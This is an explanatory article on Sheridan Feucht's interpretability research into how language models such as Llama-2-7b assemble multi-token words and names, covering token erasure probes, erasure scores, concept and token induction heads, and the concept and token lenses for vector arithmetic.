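# Sheridan Feucht's research on how language models represent words and concepts

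## Who is Sheridan Feucht, and why are tokens not words?

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that are adjusted automatically during training, so its source code explains very little about how it gets from a question to an answer. Interpretability researchers try to find that out by examining the model's internals. Sheridan Feucht, a doctoral student in computer science at Northeastern University in Boston, studies how models represent words, names and their meanings, which is the part of the field nearest to linguistics.

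Feucht's curriculum vitae, from the first year of the doctorate, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from Brown University (May 2023) and courses in syntax and psycholinguistics. From February 2022 to September 2023, Feucht worked in Ellie Pavlick's laboratory at Brown, testing whether image-recognition networks can judge if two shapes are the same, including shapes they weren't trained on. David Bau and Byron Wallace supervise the doctoral work at Northeastern. On a personal website, Feucht describes an interest in "taking apart language models in order to figure out how they work" and asks whether neural models "understand" language as humans do. The website still describes Feucht as a first-year student, but the January slides for *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) list Feucht as a third-year student with a three-month research fellowship at Goodfire, an interpretability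 company. The fellowship had ended by May, according to the programme of PRISM, a Harvard reading club where Feucht gave a talk.

Feucht's public statements are few and mostly concern research. The longest is an essay, *Solving Syllogisms is Not Intelligence* (Feucht, 2025). In it, Feucht gives up the view that a "truly" intelligent system would encode abstract relations such as same and different and would have no trouble with syllogisms, a view close to the undergraduate work on shapes. The main evidence comes from interviews that the Soviet neuropsychologist A. R. Luria held in Uzbekistan in 1931. Luria told a villager that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. The man declined to answer because he had never seen them. Feucht reads this as unfamiliarity with classroom puzzles, and also cites a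 psychology experiment in which 62% of respondents did not accept a formally valid conclusion about a student going to the library, because nobody had told them whether the library was open. The argument works well against treating logic puzzles as a universal test of human intelligence. It shows less about machines, because a person who refuses a puzzle may still be able to solve it, and a model's wrong answer needs a separate explanation.

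On the social network Bluesky, Feucht (2025) described the research question as whether language models are "mindless token-shifters" or build meaningful representations of language. In another post, Feucht praised a study of how models encode patients' race and gender in clinical tasks, writing that racism and misogyny in medicine are "genuinely dangerous" and that anyone using models in clinics needs to track the models' biases. In posts up to July 2025, Feucht gave no view on risk from advanced AI.

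### How a model cuts up text

Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts every input into fragments from a fixed list. Developers usually make this list before training the model, with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring fragments that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair to the list, and repeats until the list reaches the planned size. Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, has a list of about 32,000 tokens, and the later Llama-3-8b has about 128,000.

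Tokenizers split text based on how often strings of characters occur, not on what they mean. A common word such as "fish" gets its own token, while rarer words are split into pieces. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of awkward splits. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens is "north" or "east", and "astern" is a nautical word for "behind". The tokenizer also splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". Capitalization can change the split, so "Hawaii" becomes "Hawai" and "i", but "hawaii" becomes "ha", "w", "ai" and "i". The two spellings of the same place name share only the final "i" token.

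Surprisingly, these odd splits have few visible effects on what large models can do unless a tester looks for the weakness, as Feucht and colleagues note from earlier work. So the model must somehow turn "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" into whatever it needs to write sensibly about the northeastern United States.

A bigger list of tokens would fix "northeastern", but the same gap exists between whole words and the phrases they form. Many phrases are compositional, meaning that a reader can work out the whole from the parts and the grammar. Anyone who knows "green" and "chair" understands "green chair". But "break a leg", read literally, describes an injury, while people say it to wish a performer luck. "Neil Young" combines a common first name with a common surname (or an adjective), and neither word indicates a Canadian songwriter. The link between the name and the man is arbitrary, so a speaker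 has to have learned it and stored it somewhere.

Linguists use the term "lexical item" for a word, name or fixed phrase that works as a single unit of meaning. A dictionary tries to record roughly the lexical items that human speakers know. Feucht and colleagues reason that if a language model handles "northeastern", "Neil Young" and "break a leg" correctly, and their meanings don't follow from their tokens, then training must have produced some store that maps sequences of tokens to lexical items. They call this hypothesised store an implicit vocabulary, and it need not take the form of a list.

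The mismatch also complicates simple experiments on meaning. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues built word2vec, a system that gives every word one vector (an ordered list of numbers), and found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" leads to "queen". To try the same arithmetic in a modern model, a researcher first has to decide which vector to use for each word. Feucht points out in the January slides that the model's token vectors don't work for this, because "northeastern" has four token vectors and none of them represents the whole word.

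### Hidden states, attention heads and linear probes

To look for a vector that represents the whole word, we have to look further inside the model. A model first replaces each token with a vector, which in Llama-2-7b has about four thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through processing stages called layers, 32 of them in this model, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position in the text. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to calculate how likely each token in its list is to come next.

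Each layer has two main kinds of component. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, consists of thousands of simple units called neurons and processes each position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares the hidden state at the current position with those at earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to mix information that it adds to the current hidden state. In models of this kind, heads can't use information from later positions. When the model computes the hidden state for "Star" in "Star Wars", it can at most predict that "Wars" will follow. The last token of a name is therefore the first position where the model has the whole name available.

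To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers often train a linear probe. Suppose the question is whether the hidden state at "Wars", in layer 5, still records that the previous token was "Star". A researcher runs ordinary text through the model, saves the layer-5 hidden states, and pairs each with the token that came before it. The probe gives every token in the list a score, which is just a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state:

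scores = W·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, and W and b are numbers that the researcher adjusts until the right token tends to get the highest score. The researcher then measures how often the probe picks the right token on new text. The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself, and its success would reveal less about the hidden state. But when a simple probe fails, the information may be gone, or it may still be there in a form that weighted sums cannot extract.

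Even a successful probe has a limit, since it can also find information that the model does not use for the task. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied an example in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, done with Goodfire. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds six and eight to get 14, then turns 14 into February. It does not step six places round a circle of months, although probes find the months laid out in a circle in the hidden states at the month's own token. At the final position of the question, where the model forms its answer, the answer has begun to emerge by layer 18, but probes cannot reliably find the circle there until layers 22 to 25.

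Intervening on the model gave stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied part of the hidden state from a month question into an unrelated addition prompt (patching). In over 60% of cases, the model then output the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100 (114 as well as 14). It never output a month. Even when the model had answered the month question incorrectly, as with twenty months after October, 63% of interventions produced the correct sum. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

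Probes can also be used in such tests. The same team trained probes on plain addition to read a sum n as a position on circles of different sizes, by predicting sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T). With T = 10 the position gives the last digit of the sum, and with T = 2 it gives odd or even. They then used the probes in reverse, rewriting the hidden state so that it encoded a different sum. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. Edits of this kind did shift the answers on months, weekdays and hours, even though the probes had not been trained on any of these. The edit had to be ten times the natural strength, though, which the researchers take as a sign that these features alone may not override later processing. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator*, a post about the results, presents such knowledge as a path to better debugging, control and design of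 AI, but results from one model doing small sums are limited evidence for that.

### What researchers knew before 2024

On the web page for their paper, Feucht and colleagues say they probed last token positions because of an earlier finding about how models recall facts. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which used a method called causal tracing. They scrambled the model's input for a subject such as "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer gave the right answer about it, then restored individual hidden states from an undamaged run to see which ones brought the answer back. The last token of the subject mattered a great deal. For the Space Needle, this token is "le", a fragment that means nothing by itself.

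A year later, Mor Geva and colleagues described a sequence of steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In early layers, the model collects information about the subject at the subject's last token, a stage they named subject enrichment. Information about what the prompt asks for then moves to the end of the prompt, and the model extracts the matching attribute from the enriched subject. Feucht and colleagues cite similar findings from two other groups. One used the same dataset, so it is weaker independent support, and the other studied how models look up an athlete's sport.

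A plausible reason for the pattern is that the model sees only the text before each token. Adding information about Seattle at "Space" would be premature, because the text might continue as "Space Jam" or "Space Station". But "The", "E" and "iff" leave little doubt about which tower is coming, and Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that a model may identify the Eiffel Tower before its name is complete.

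Evidence about words, as opposed to facts, came from studies of single neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied models with a modified design and found neurons in early layers that fire on the last tokens of multi-token words, famous names, compound words and LaTeX typesetting commands. Some neurons in late layers seem to do the reverse, turning an internal representation back into tokens. For example, one might make "rag" more likely after "st" as part of writing "straggler". Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2023 that some neurons in another family of models respond to several unrelated items, including "Bloomington" and "apple developer". Such a neuron cannot be the vocabulary entry for a single word, so if models have an implicit vocabulary, it is probably spread over many neurons.

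By 2024, researchers had good evidence that a name's last token position accumulates information about the thing named, but they did not know what happened to the name's spelling. Feucht and colleagues expected the hidden state at "Wars" to keep some record of "Star". They found instead that such records become harder to recover in the early layers, and they called this effect token erasure.

### Two words that change their meaning

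The name "token erasure" can be confusing because Feucht and Bau have also used "erasing" to mean a deliberate edit. The researchers observed token erasure in models that nobody had altered. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, which Feucht wrote with Rohit Gandikota, Samuel Marks and Bau, the researchers change a trained model so that it stops showing knowledge they want gone. The editing sense is the older one in Bau's group. Bau's publications include *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, a 2023 paper on image generators, again with Gandikota as first author.

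"Concept" also has more than one meaning in this research. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and co-authors separate attention heads that copy literal tokens from heads that copy meanings. There, a concept is the meaning of a single word or name, such as "windowpane". In the work on editing, a concept is a whole subject, including all its facts and vocabulary. Removing a whole subject could affect thousands of words, but it does not directly show how the model represents any one of them.

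## What happens to a word's tokens inside the model?

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to find out whether the hidden state at "Wars" retains information about "Star". Each probe used the hidden state from one layer to predict the token at one offset from the current token. Offset −1 is the previous token, 0 is the current one and +1 is the next. The researchers trained probes for offsets from −3 to +1 at all 32 layers, as well as on the vectors that enter the first layer and those that leave the last, for a total of 170 probes per model.

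The training text was 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. The main test used CounterFact, a set of factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". The researchers kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. The test therefore covers names that the models have learned something about, and leaves out invented towns and little-known people.

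On ordinary Pile text, the probes get gradually worse at identifying current and previous tokens through the layers. At the last token of a CounterFact name, their accuracy falls steeply in the early layers. By about layer 10, both "Star" and "Wars" are much harder to recover from the hidden state at "Wars". The same drop appears in Wikipedia articles, at the last tokens of multi-token words such as "intermittent" and of names marked by spaCy, a language-processing program. So CounterFact's short, formulaic sentences probably don't cause it.

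Probe accuracy drops at the last token of a subject only when the subject has more than one token. When the subject is a single token, the probes recover the token before it nearly 100% of the time. The results for the first and middle tokens of longer names are less clear. Feucht and colleagues write in one appendix that these tokens show no significant drop, and in another that they do show a drop but it is "not as drastic". The safer reading is that the drop is largest at the last token.

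The researchers use this comparison to answer the objection that the probes might fail on names because they saw few names in training. If that were the cause, the probes' accuracy would drop as much on first and middle tokens as on last ones. The researchers also counted how often the test sequences occurred in the probes' training text, and the median was zero for both names and other sequences. The effect remained after they removed the few non-name sequences that were common in training.

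### Scoring a sequence of tokens

Feucht and colleagues then used the drop to search for lexical items. They defined an erasure score, ψ, for any run of consecutive tokens from position p to position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ w(t, i) · δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

n is the number of tokens in the run, and the sum covers every position t in the run at offsets i = −1 and i = −2. Each drop δ(t, i) is the probability that the layer-1 probe gives to the correct token at t + i, minus the probability that the layer-L probe gives to the same token. The sign w(t, i) is +1 if that token lies inside the run and −1 if it comes before the start. The term δ(q, 0) is the drop for the last token at its own position. Dividing by 1 + 2n, the total number of drops, prevents long runs from scoring high merely because they have more terms.

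The researchers set L = 9 for both models after looking at the probe results. They also tried layers 5, 13, 17 and 21 on Llama-2-7b. The proportion of the sequences they found that were words or names hardly changed, but with L = 9 they found at least five times as large a share of the words in the text as with any of the other layers.

Take "Calgary", which the tokenizer splits into "Cal", "g" and "ary", with probabilities invented for this example. Suppose the probability of "ary" at its own position drops by 0.8. At "g", the probability of "Cal" drops by 0.7. At "ary", the probability of "g" drops by 0.9 and that of "Cal" by 0.6. The other three terms concern tokens before "Calgary", and their drops add up to 0.1, which the formula subtracts:

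ψ = (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.6 − 0.1) / 7 ≈ 0.41

If the run leaves out the first token and covers only "g" and "ary", the drops of 0.7 and 0.6 at "Cal" are subtracted from the score. If the 0.1 came entirely from the terms at "Cal", the score is (0.8 + 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.6) / 5 = 0.08. The formula doesn't penalize a run for leaving out the end of a word, because it never uses the tokens after the run. A run that stops too early is passed over only if the complete word scores higher.

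To divide a document into segments, the algorithm scores every run of consecutive tokens, from single tokens up to the whole text. A 500-token document has 125,250 such runs. The algorithm then goes through them from highest score to lowest, keeping each run that does not overlap one it has already kept. Single tokens fill the gaps, so the segments cover the whole document. Because the method is greedy, it never revises a choice, even when two slightly lower-scoring runs would have fitted together better.

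In a Wikipedia passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring runs of two or more tokens for Llama-2-7b were "dramatic" (0.582) and "twists" (0.555). The run ", and fast whole" was near the bottom, with a score of 0.016.

### The vocabulary that came out

Feucht and colleagues ran the algorithm on 500 Wikipedia articles, kept the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once, and averaged each one's score. This gave 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b and 892 for Llama-3-8b. The highest-scoring 50 for each model include these:

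| Model | Plausible lexical items | Doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | Mediterranean, North Dakota, Czech Republic, intermittently | enn State, Eurocop, 0 Women, began operations |
| Llama-3-8b | Swahili, Chuck Liddell, Royal Navy, São Paulo | 1992 births, an unincorpor, Elisio de Med, its population was |

Several of the doubtful entries stop partway through a word or name, as might be expected when the formula doesn't penalize missing endings. On Pile text, a row of 72 equals signs had the fourth-highest score for Llama-2-7b.

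For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the Wikipedia sequences were multi-token words or names. That figure is the sum of 30.6% for words and 14.3% for names, so it is too high if one-word names such as "Kuwait" counted in both groups. The method found only about 1.6% of all the multi-token words or names in the articles, a measure called recall. Recall was probably low partly because a sequence had to occur twice, and many words appear just once in 500 articles. For Llama-3-8b, about 5% of the sequences were words or names and recall was close to zero.

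The researchers explain the difference by the size of the token lists. Llama-3-8b's list is four times as long, so more words have a token of their own, and its implicit vocabulary seems to consist of longer phrases and pieces of code. This is plausible, but multi-token words were hardly scarce. The researchers tested Llama-3-8b's probes on the last tokens of 91,935 of them in Wikipedia text. (They split the text at spaces, so a word with a comma attached can count as a multi-token word.)

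Many of Llama-3-8b's sequences are also stock phrases from Wikipedia pages, such as "External links", which occurred 69 times, and "may refer to:". These phrases are compositional, so they don't fit the researchers' description of lexical items. Erasure may partly reflect how familiar a sequence is from training, a possibility Feucht and colleagues mention but did not test. They also acknowledge that nobody has a reference list of what a model treats as a unit. Without one, a high score for "began operations" could be a mistake of the method or a real entry in the model's vocabulary, and the 44.9% measures agreement with a rough substitute for that unknown vocabulary.

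### What a failed probe can show

A failed linear probe cannot establish that the model deletes a word's tokens, although the term "erasure" suggests it does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. A linear probe can also fail because researchers chose the wrong target for it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes for the state of a game board had high error rates until researchers redefined what the probes should detect.

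Some evidence suggests that token information does survive. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the current token in several newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy fell towards the middle layers and then partly recovered. The current token can only be guessed from earlier positions, so most of the recovered information must have stayed at the token's own position in a form the middle-layer probes couldn't decode. This is the closest result to a replication of token erasure in other models, but it covers all tokens without separating out the last tokens of words and names.

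A mathematical result supports this. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions about a model's design and training, two different texts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last position. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same state. So the hidden state at "Wars" depends on whether "Star" or something else came before it. However, the difference may be too small for the model to use, and their method for recovering a text needs the hidden states at every position.

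Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tried to recover whole names from the hidden state at each name's last token. They fed that state back into the same model with no other text, adding only a trained vector that served as an instruction to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. The same method reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences, even when it was trained on such sequences. How often a name appeared in training data affected recovery more than how many tokens it had.

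Linear probes do worse on the earlier tokens of names than on those of ordinary text, yet a model can write names out far more often than random sequences. Both results make sense if the hidden state holds something like an identifier for the whole name, which later layers can turn back into spelling. An implicit vocabulary would provide such identifiers, and this may be the best argument for one. But Morand and colleagues used Pythia and Phi models, and neither team measured both effects in the same hidden states. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) extracted information about written form from last-token hidden states in Llama-2-7b, which is another reason not to take "erasure" literally.

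### Looking for the whole word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) were working at about the same time as Feucht's group. In *From Tokens to Words*, they looked for the assembled word instead of the missing tokens. They compared real words with nonwords made by shuffling tokens between words, while keeping typical endings at the end. A simple classifier, which compared each hidden state with its four nearest examples, told the two groups apart with 89% accuracy at the last token in layer 13 of Llama-2-7b, but only 61% at the second-to-last token. The difference between words and nonwords therefore depends on the word being complete, and common combinations of tokens don't explain it.

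In another experiment, the researchers gave the model the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and replaced X with the hidden state from a word's last token. Llama-2-7b wrote out the original multi-token word in 64% of cases when the hidden state came from layers 5 to 7. For 22.6% of words, no layer's hidden state produced the word. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's "inner lexicon" may lack these words, but this failure is as ambiguous as a failed probe.

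*Token Erasure* contains no interventions, so its evidence is correlational. Kaplan and colleagues did intervene, after first splitting single-token words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and finding the whole word in the hidden state at the second part 85% of the time. When they removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word, in about 5% of layers, the rate fell to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs made little difference. The test is slightly circular, since removing vectors that resemble a word naturally makes the hidden state resemble it less.

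Their test with capital cities avoids the problem because it measures the model's answers. The model gave the right capital 88% of the time when the country's name was split in two. Removing outputs at random lowered this to 74%, and removing the outputs that resembled the country's name lowered it to 41%.

Kaplan and colleagues studied Mistral-7B and Yi-6B as well as the two Llama models. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that Gemma, Qwen and Llama models rebuild whole words internally when the input is split into single characters. The highest recovery scores ranged from 51.1 to 96.8, depending on the model and dataset. Feucht and colleagues used idioms as an example but did not probe them as a group. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) traces most idiom processing to early layers and final tokens.

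In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2's weights to calculate which earlier tokens would draw the most attention in the first layer, without probes or input text. For "iens", "sap" ranked first in two heads, as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" ranked highest in one head. This supports the idea that early layers combine the parts of a word or name, but doesn't show where a model stores the result.

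Models may also differ in how they combine the parts of a word. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, ran the two halves of a word through a model separately, added the vectors, and checked whether the sum matched the whole word's vector after a rotation of the vector space. It often did at most depths in Gemma 2 and Aya. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the match was moderate before the first layer and disappeared almost immediately afterwards. It returned in the middle layers when the model saw both halves together, which Peng and colleagues take as a possible sign that Llama models rely more on memorized words. If so, an implicit vocabulary might be unusually easy to find in Llama models, and results from two of them might not apply to other models.

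The most detailed causal test is in Busigin and Pinter's *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026). They split single-token words in two and compared the hidden state near the end of the model with the intact word's. Llama-2-7b rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but rebuilds "error" badly from "err" and "or". When they copied the output of layer 1's attention heads from a successful word into a failed one with the same second token, the result moved 53% of the way towards the successful word. For pairs that shared their first token, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output moved the result only 1% of the way, while copying the MLP's output moved it 53%. So attention brings in information about the first token, and the MLP combines it with the second. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, though some models needed more layers.

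They also argue that the MLP does not look words up in a store, because the quality of the rebuilt word changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP's output up or down. That conclusion seems too strong, because any lookup would have happened before they scaled the output, and scaling a retrieved entry could change the quality just as smoothly. Their method also needs a single-token version of every word for comparison, so they had to leave out rare words and names that tokenizers always split, including "northeastern".

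## How does a model copy a word's meaning rather than its spelling?

Language models constantly copy from earlier text because the documents they learn from are full of repetition. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues described attention heads that do this copying and named them induction heads. If token A was immediately followed by token B earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely to come next when A appears again. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which records in B's hidden state that the previous token was A. When A returns, the induction head finds the position with that record and copies the token there. Models acquire these heads early in training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that when this happens depends on how much text the model processes per training step,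 and that model size makes no significant difference.

Copying one token at a time doesn't help much with translation. The French "pommes de terre" takes four tokens and "potatoes" takes two, and no token in one corresponds to a token in the other. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose that models handle such cases with concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name and work in parallel with the token induction heads that copy the next literal token.

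The idea that language models may have two routes for copying comes from the psychology of reading. Many psychologists think people read by two routes, one that turns letters into sounds and one that goes directly from a written word to its meaning. In deep dyslexia, brain damage disables the letter route. In 1966 John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". He could reach roughly the right meaning but could not read individual letters. If language models have two routes for copying, then damaging one should produce similar errors and leave the other working.

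### Finding the heads with "waxwing"

To find concept induction heads, Feucht and colleagues tested every attention head in four models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Their example is the bird name "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The test has three steps:

1. Write a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing". After a line break, repeat the random tokens and add only "w". A model that copies will continue with "ax".
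2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens. Now there is no earlier "waxwing" to copy.
3. Run the corrupted prompt, but at the last random token before the final "w", replace one head's output with its output from the original prompt. Measure how much the probability of "ax" after "w" rises.

A head that copies only the next token would contribute "w", which the prompt already supplies. If the head makes "ax" more likely, it must have carried information about a token two steps ahead, and perhaps about the whole word. The concept copying score of a head is its average effect over 1,024 words and names from CounterFact:

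score = average of [P(second token | patched prompt) − P(second token | corrupted prompt)]

To find token induction heads, the researchers put random tokens in place of the word and measured the rise for the first of them.

Single heads have tiny effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b, head 1 of layer 14, scores 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point, which is roughly ten times the runner-up's score. A head could also pass the test by copying short lists of arbitrary tokens. To check for this, the researchers measured the rise for the second random token, and the largest effects were at most a third as large as for real names. Few heads ranked high on both the token score and the concept score.

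Token heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". This fits the evidence that a word's meaning collects at its last token. Across all heads in the model, the token copying score correlates with attention to the next token at 0.63, and the concept copying score correlates more weakly, at 0.44, with attention to the last token of the coming word. Head 2 of layer 11 has the third-highest token copying score but also attends to "ane". Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word.

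### Removing one kind of head at a time

Because each head contributes so little, the stronger evidence comes from disabling many at once. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words followed by a second list, such as the English translations, and asked for the tenth item. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text, starting from the top of each ranking. In Llama-2-7b, the results separated clearly:

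| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Copying random tokens | little change | accuracy collapses |
| Copying or capitalizing English words | accuracy stays high | accuracy stays high |

The last row is what two routes predict, since a model can copy an English word either by its tokens or by its meaning.

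With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b also began to paraphrase. The researchers asked it to copy a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". It wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines", dropping "not without pleasure" and changing the preposition. Llama-3-8b turned a four-line Python loop into an equivalent single line. These errors resemble the dyslexic patient's, but they are individual examples, and not all of them preserve the meaning. Llama-2-7b's version of the same Python code was wrong. When it had to copy a whole vocabulary list, it wrote sentences using the words instead. The high copying accuracy in the table therefore overstates how well the damaged model copies, because it covers only the first token of one item.

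The separation is weaker in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also harms the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token heads also harms translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion, so its two kinds of head may not have fully separated. The pattern is also weaker for single-token words, even in Llama-2-7b. Disabling concept heads harms translation less when the French word is one token long. Token heads can probably help there, because copying the token also copies the word.

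### Changing the word or changing the language

If concept heads carry meanings, their output should work in any language the model knows. Feucht and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7b with two translation prompts, each with five worked examples. One prompt was to translate a word from Spanish into Italian, and the other was to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They copied the outputs of the top 80 concept heads at the end of the Spanish-Italian prompt into the same position in the Japanese-Chinese prompt. When the Spanish word meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". According to slides by Feucht from January 2026, the model produced the copied concept almost 40% of the time, close to its normal accuracy at Japanese-Chinese translation. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if it contained the expected word or was contained in it.

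This experiment also helps distinguish concept heads from function vector heads, which Eric Todd, a co-author of the paper, and colleagues described in 2024. Function vector heads carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as "give the opposite". Disabling them harms translation as much as disabling concept heads does, because translation requires information about both the word and the task. But transplanting their outputs changes the output language rather than the word being translated. When the researchers moved function vector outputs from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, Llama-2-7b translated the German word into English instead of Russian.

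The split between concept heads and function vector heads is less clean than these two examples suggest. Function vector outputs from the Spanish-Italian prompt did not make the model answer the Japanese-Chinese prompt in Italian. Concept patching worked worst on the French-English and German-Russian prompts, where function vector patching worked best, so no pair of prompts shows both effects at their strongest. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also has the highest function vector score.

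### What later work found about the two routes

In earlier checkpoints from OLMo-2-7b's training, some of its top concept heads were good at copying tokens. Concept heads might therefore develop from token heads, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea by training two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one model, the training ignored errors on any token that completed a pair already seen in the passage, which was 31.7% of all tokens. That model had much less to gain from learning to copy, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the other model's.

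It still developed concept heads and function vector heads. It scored 19.5% on 34 tasks, such as naming a capital, where examples in the prompt show what to do but the model has to know the answer itself. The ordinary model scored 20.6%. When none of the examples contained the correct answer, it outscored the ordinary model by 22.1% to 15.1%. The semantic route therefore doesn't seem to need a strong token route to develop. But both models were weak, with translation scores of 4% to 6%, and some copying survived, so the experiment doesn't show that concept heads could develop with no token copying at all.

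Other groups have found the distinction useful for tasks that Feucht's team did not study. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) examined how models choose a pronoun for a technician when the text first calls the technician "they" and then mentions a customer called "she". The researchers found two competing routes. In the concept route, a small group of heads retrieves the occupation and its pronoun as a unit. The token route, which is more widely spread, repeats the most recent pronoun. The concept route carries stereotypes, such as "he" for any technician, along with the correct pronoun, so copying by meaning can introduce an error that is not in the text.

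Token copying may also be more complicated than the A-B-A rule. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) studied 16 heads that retrieve content from far back in a long text, and compared them with four simple rules for choosing which earlier occurrence of a token to copy from, such as the longest match with the preceding text. The rules achieved 53% to 60% of the improvement gained by following the heads' choices. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied why a model repeats an item in a list of alternatives, using the induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b. It found that these heads' attention depends on the order of the items.

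### The concept lens and the token lens

A head's weights can also be used without its attention pattern. Once a head has settled on a position, it multiplies the hidden state there, x, by two matrices. In Llama-2-7b, the first matrix, V, compresses about four thousand numbers into 128, and the second, O, expands them again into a vector that the model adds to the current position. If all of a head's attention falls on one word, its contribution is simply OVx. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht and colleagues add up these products for the top 80 concept heads to make the concept lens:

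L = Σ OᵢVᵢ, where i runs over the 80 heads

The token lens is the same sum over the top 80 token heads. Multiplying a hidden state by either matrix extracts what the corresponding heads would copy from it. Adding together heads from different layers doesn't exactly match anything the model does, but it had worked well for Todd and colleagues.

The researchers used the lenses to revive the word2vec arithmetic of "king − man + woman = queen". They put each word after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and saved the hidden state at the word's last token. They then calculated

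L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

and checked whether the nearest vector was L·Beijing. With the concept lens, the nearest neighbour was correct 80% of the time, against 47% for raw hidden states. For capital cities, this matched the model's accuracy when it answered the question directly after five examples. The test is easier than it may sound, because the candidates are only the words in that task's dataset. On the other hand, the words in the sum remain possible answers, and many of the errors consist of choosing one of them.

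The token lens does better when the relation concerns written form, as in "coding − code + dance = dancing". Plural nouns work with both lenses, since "cows" differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling. The "-s" on a verb such as "searches" works only with the token lens, perhaps because it marks grammatical agreement and adds little meaning. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, neither lens beats a sum over all the model's heads.

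The geometry means that opposites cannot work, because the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step back, which is true only if both words have the same vector. Relations in which many words share one answer, such as a word and its first letter, may not form parallelograms either. Linking national parks to their states also fails, possibly because the model does not encode such facts in this simple form. Accuracy on currencies falls without the introductory phrase, since a word like "real" is hard to recognize as money alone.

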